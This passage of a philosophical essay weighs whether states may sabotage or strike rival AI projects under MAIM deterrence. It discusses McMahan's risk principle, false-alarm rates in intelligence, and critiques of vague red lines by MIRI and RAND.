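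In the other case, a head of state finds the use of nuclear weapons so abhorrent that he knows he would never order it. He alone can release the weapons, and nobody can discover that he is bluffing. His bluff would save millions of lives with no risk that anyone would fire. But his officers would believe the threat and intend to obey him, so the policy would still involve the forbidden intention. McMahan thinks that condemning the policy would be absurd and that the leader probably has a duty to adopt it.

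McMahan argues that if a leader does nothing wrong because his officers are responsible for their own intentions, citizens could say the same about their leaders. If a president may cause officers to have a wrongful intention, voters may demand a policy that causes a president to have one, and the argument from wrongful intentions no longer gives them any reason to oppose the deterrent.

### The risk of doing wrong

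McMahan would replace the principle about intentions with one about risk. On his version, it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk acting wrongly or to support a policy that carries such a risk, especially when others would do the wrongful act in one's name. A person can risk doing something deliberate, even though they could always decide against it. For example, a man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone, even if he has no plan to.

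This principle condemns Incertia as well as Sinceria, and it permits the secret bluff. It is still deontological, because it forbids people to risk doing wrong themselves rather than requiring them to minimise the wrong that anyone does. But it isn't absolute. The objection may be outweighed if giving up deterrence would have much worse consequences than keeping it, so the verdict depends on the size of the risk. McMahan is therefore closer to Kavka than their disagreement about intentions suggests, since Kavka's own argument allows a deterrer to run only a small risk of committing the forbidden act.

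A government with a standing policy of sabotage might hope to avoid a wrongful intention by not deciding in advance whether it would bomb a data centre full of people. Its position would be much like Incertia's. A rival that sensed its hesitation might be more willing to start an intelligence recursion, and the cabinet would then have to decide within a few weeks, with missiles ready and under pressure from its generals. By leaving the decision open, the government accepts the risk of ordering a wrongful strike, whether or not it intends one.

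A president who privately resolved never to bomb the building would not have the perfect control that McMahan imagines either, since the plans and the trained officers would pass to the next president. Covert sabotage might need even less encouragement from above. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber commands already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job, and need little excuse to develop attacks on data centres. They offer this as evidence that states will take AI seriously, but it also means that many of the people preparing an attack may know little about the conditions that would justify it.

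Automation would remove some of these people from the decision. A deterrer might hide malicious software in a rival's data centre and set it to corrupt any training run above a certain size. On Farrell's account, the deterrer would then have to justify only installing the software, but that justification would have to cover everything the software might later do, including attacks on harmless projects. A human commander could notice that the rival had stopped its recursion or that the run was training a weather model, but the software would attack anyway. An automatic gun on Farrell's island would likewise shoot the man who had changed his mind.

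### How often the deterrer would hit the wrong project

The defence of sabotage as a permissible act is weakened if a state intends to strike only dangerous projects but is bad at recognising them, as it may be. A hunter who fires at every rustle in the bushes may likewise sincerely intend to shoot only deer, but if he knows that most of the rustling comes from hikers, his good intention does not excuse him.

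Suppose a deterrer monitors 100 foreign AI projects over several years, and 5 of them are dangerous. Its intelligence service catches 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. On average, it will raise 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. If the deterrer strikes at every alarm, about two thirds of its strikes (9.5 out of 14) will hit a harmless project. This happens because harmless projects are so much more common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

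The result is sensitive to these assumptions:

| Dangerous projects among 100 | Share of dangerous projects caught | Share of harmless projects wrongly flagged | Expected true and false alarms | Share of strikes on harmless projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 4.5 and 9.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 and 9.9 | 92% |
| 5 | 99% | 30% | 4.95 and 28.5 | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 and 0.95 | 17% |

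The third row represents a government terrified of missing a dangerous project. It catches almost all of them, but only by treating nearly a third of the harmless ones as threats. Fear would push governments toward this policy. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state that misses a rival's breakthrough could lose its independence, so a frightened government might think it safer to attack than to wait for better information. Its rival would know this and might strike first to avoid the attack.

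A policy can be justified even if most of its strikes are mistakes. If each strike only wasted a few weeks of computation, a state might accept nine or ten mistakes to stop four or five potential catastrophes, and pay compensation for the mistakes. Missile strikes are harder to justify because they would kill people at harmless projects who had done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. False alarms also raise the risk of war by increasing the number of strikes. If every strike carried a 1% chance of starting a war, 14 strikes would carry a combined chance of about 13%, compared with about 4% if the state struck only the dangerous projects it detected.

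Mistakes on this scale also undermine the defence, borrowed from Lewis, that a strike on a harmless project was the best gamble at the time. In the first row, a project that triggers an alarm has only about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, so a government that understood the figures could not claim to have been confident. It would need more evidence before taking any lethal action.

A second check would help if it were independent of the first. Retesting the 14 flagged projects with the same error rates would leave about 4 dangerous projects and 1 harmless one, so only about a fifth of the strikes would be mistakes. But the two tests together would miss nearly 1 dangerous project in 5. In practice, both checks might also be wrong for the same reason. Arnold's AI Frontiers article describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude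 that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. A satellite photograph of the new buildings and an intercepted invoice for the chips would both seem to confirm the analysts' mistake.

### What spies can see

Arnold's main worry is that spies may track the wrong things. MAIM relies heavily on computing power, chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to observe, but new algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let it use less hardware than American developers did. States might also spread false information to hide their progress. According to AI Frontiers, espionage good enough to reveal how close a rival was to superintelligence might also be good enough to steal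 its methods, so the rival could not easily distinguish monitoring from theft.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, thinks the lack of clear red lines is MAIM's main weakness. A red line is a limit that a deterrer warns its rival not to cross. He argues that deterrence succeeds only if the rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterrer can communicate the line and see when the rival crosses it. If the line is fully automated AI research, a crossing is hard to see. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack individually, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing". Progress in one area also carries over to others, so a company that builds a better programming model for its customers has probably built a better AI researcher too, whether or not it meant to.

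Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend a model's abilities after training by giving it new tools or further instruction. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance, and MIRI doubts that any state could do so closely enough or respond fast enough.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, Michael Mazarr doubts that any decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields much sooner than others. If he is right, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues earlier warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on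 paranoia". Mazarr would prefer that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

He also recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike cannot destroy it. This might discourage an attack, but it would make monitoring harder and give a suspicious rival less evidence that American projects were harmless. His proposal avoids this problem only if both states are confident enough in their own defences not to need that evidence.

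Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not need precise limits. The United States threatens a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

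This is a good answer to the claim that a vague threat can't deter, but it does less to show that a strike would be justified. A vague law is tolerable largely because a court hears both sides before anyone goes to prison, and MAIM has no court. Vagueness also weakens the argument that the developer state had fair warning, on which Farrell's defence of enforcement depends. And if a deterrer uses sabotage to show a rival where the line is, the rival may find out only after being punished for crossing it. That might be acceptable if the punishment is a corrupted training run, but not if it is a strike that kills people.

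Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a fair comparison must include the panicked attacks that states might launch if they had agreed on no limits. McMahan's principle allows good consequences to outweigh the objection to risking a wrongful strike, and MAIM's consequences might do so if it reduced the number of those attacks. But the deterrer would have to show that its own policy made mistakes less likely, and the inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want are the most promising way to do that. In the example, inspectors who cut the rate of wrongly flagged projects from 10% to 1% would reduce the share of mistaken strikes from about two thirds to about one sixth. Until a deterrer has such access, an alarm gives it a stronger reason to demand an inspection than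 to strike.
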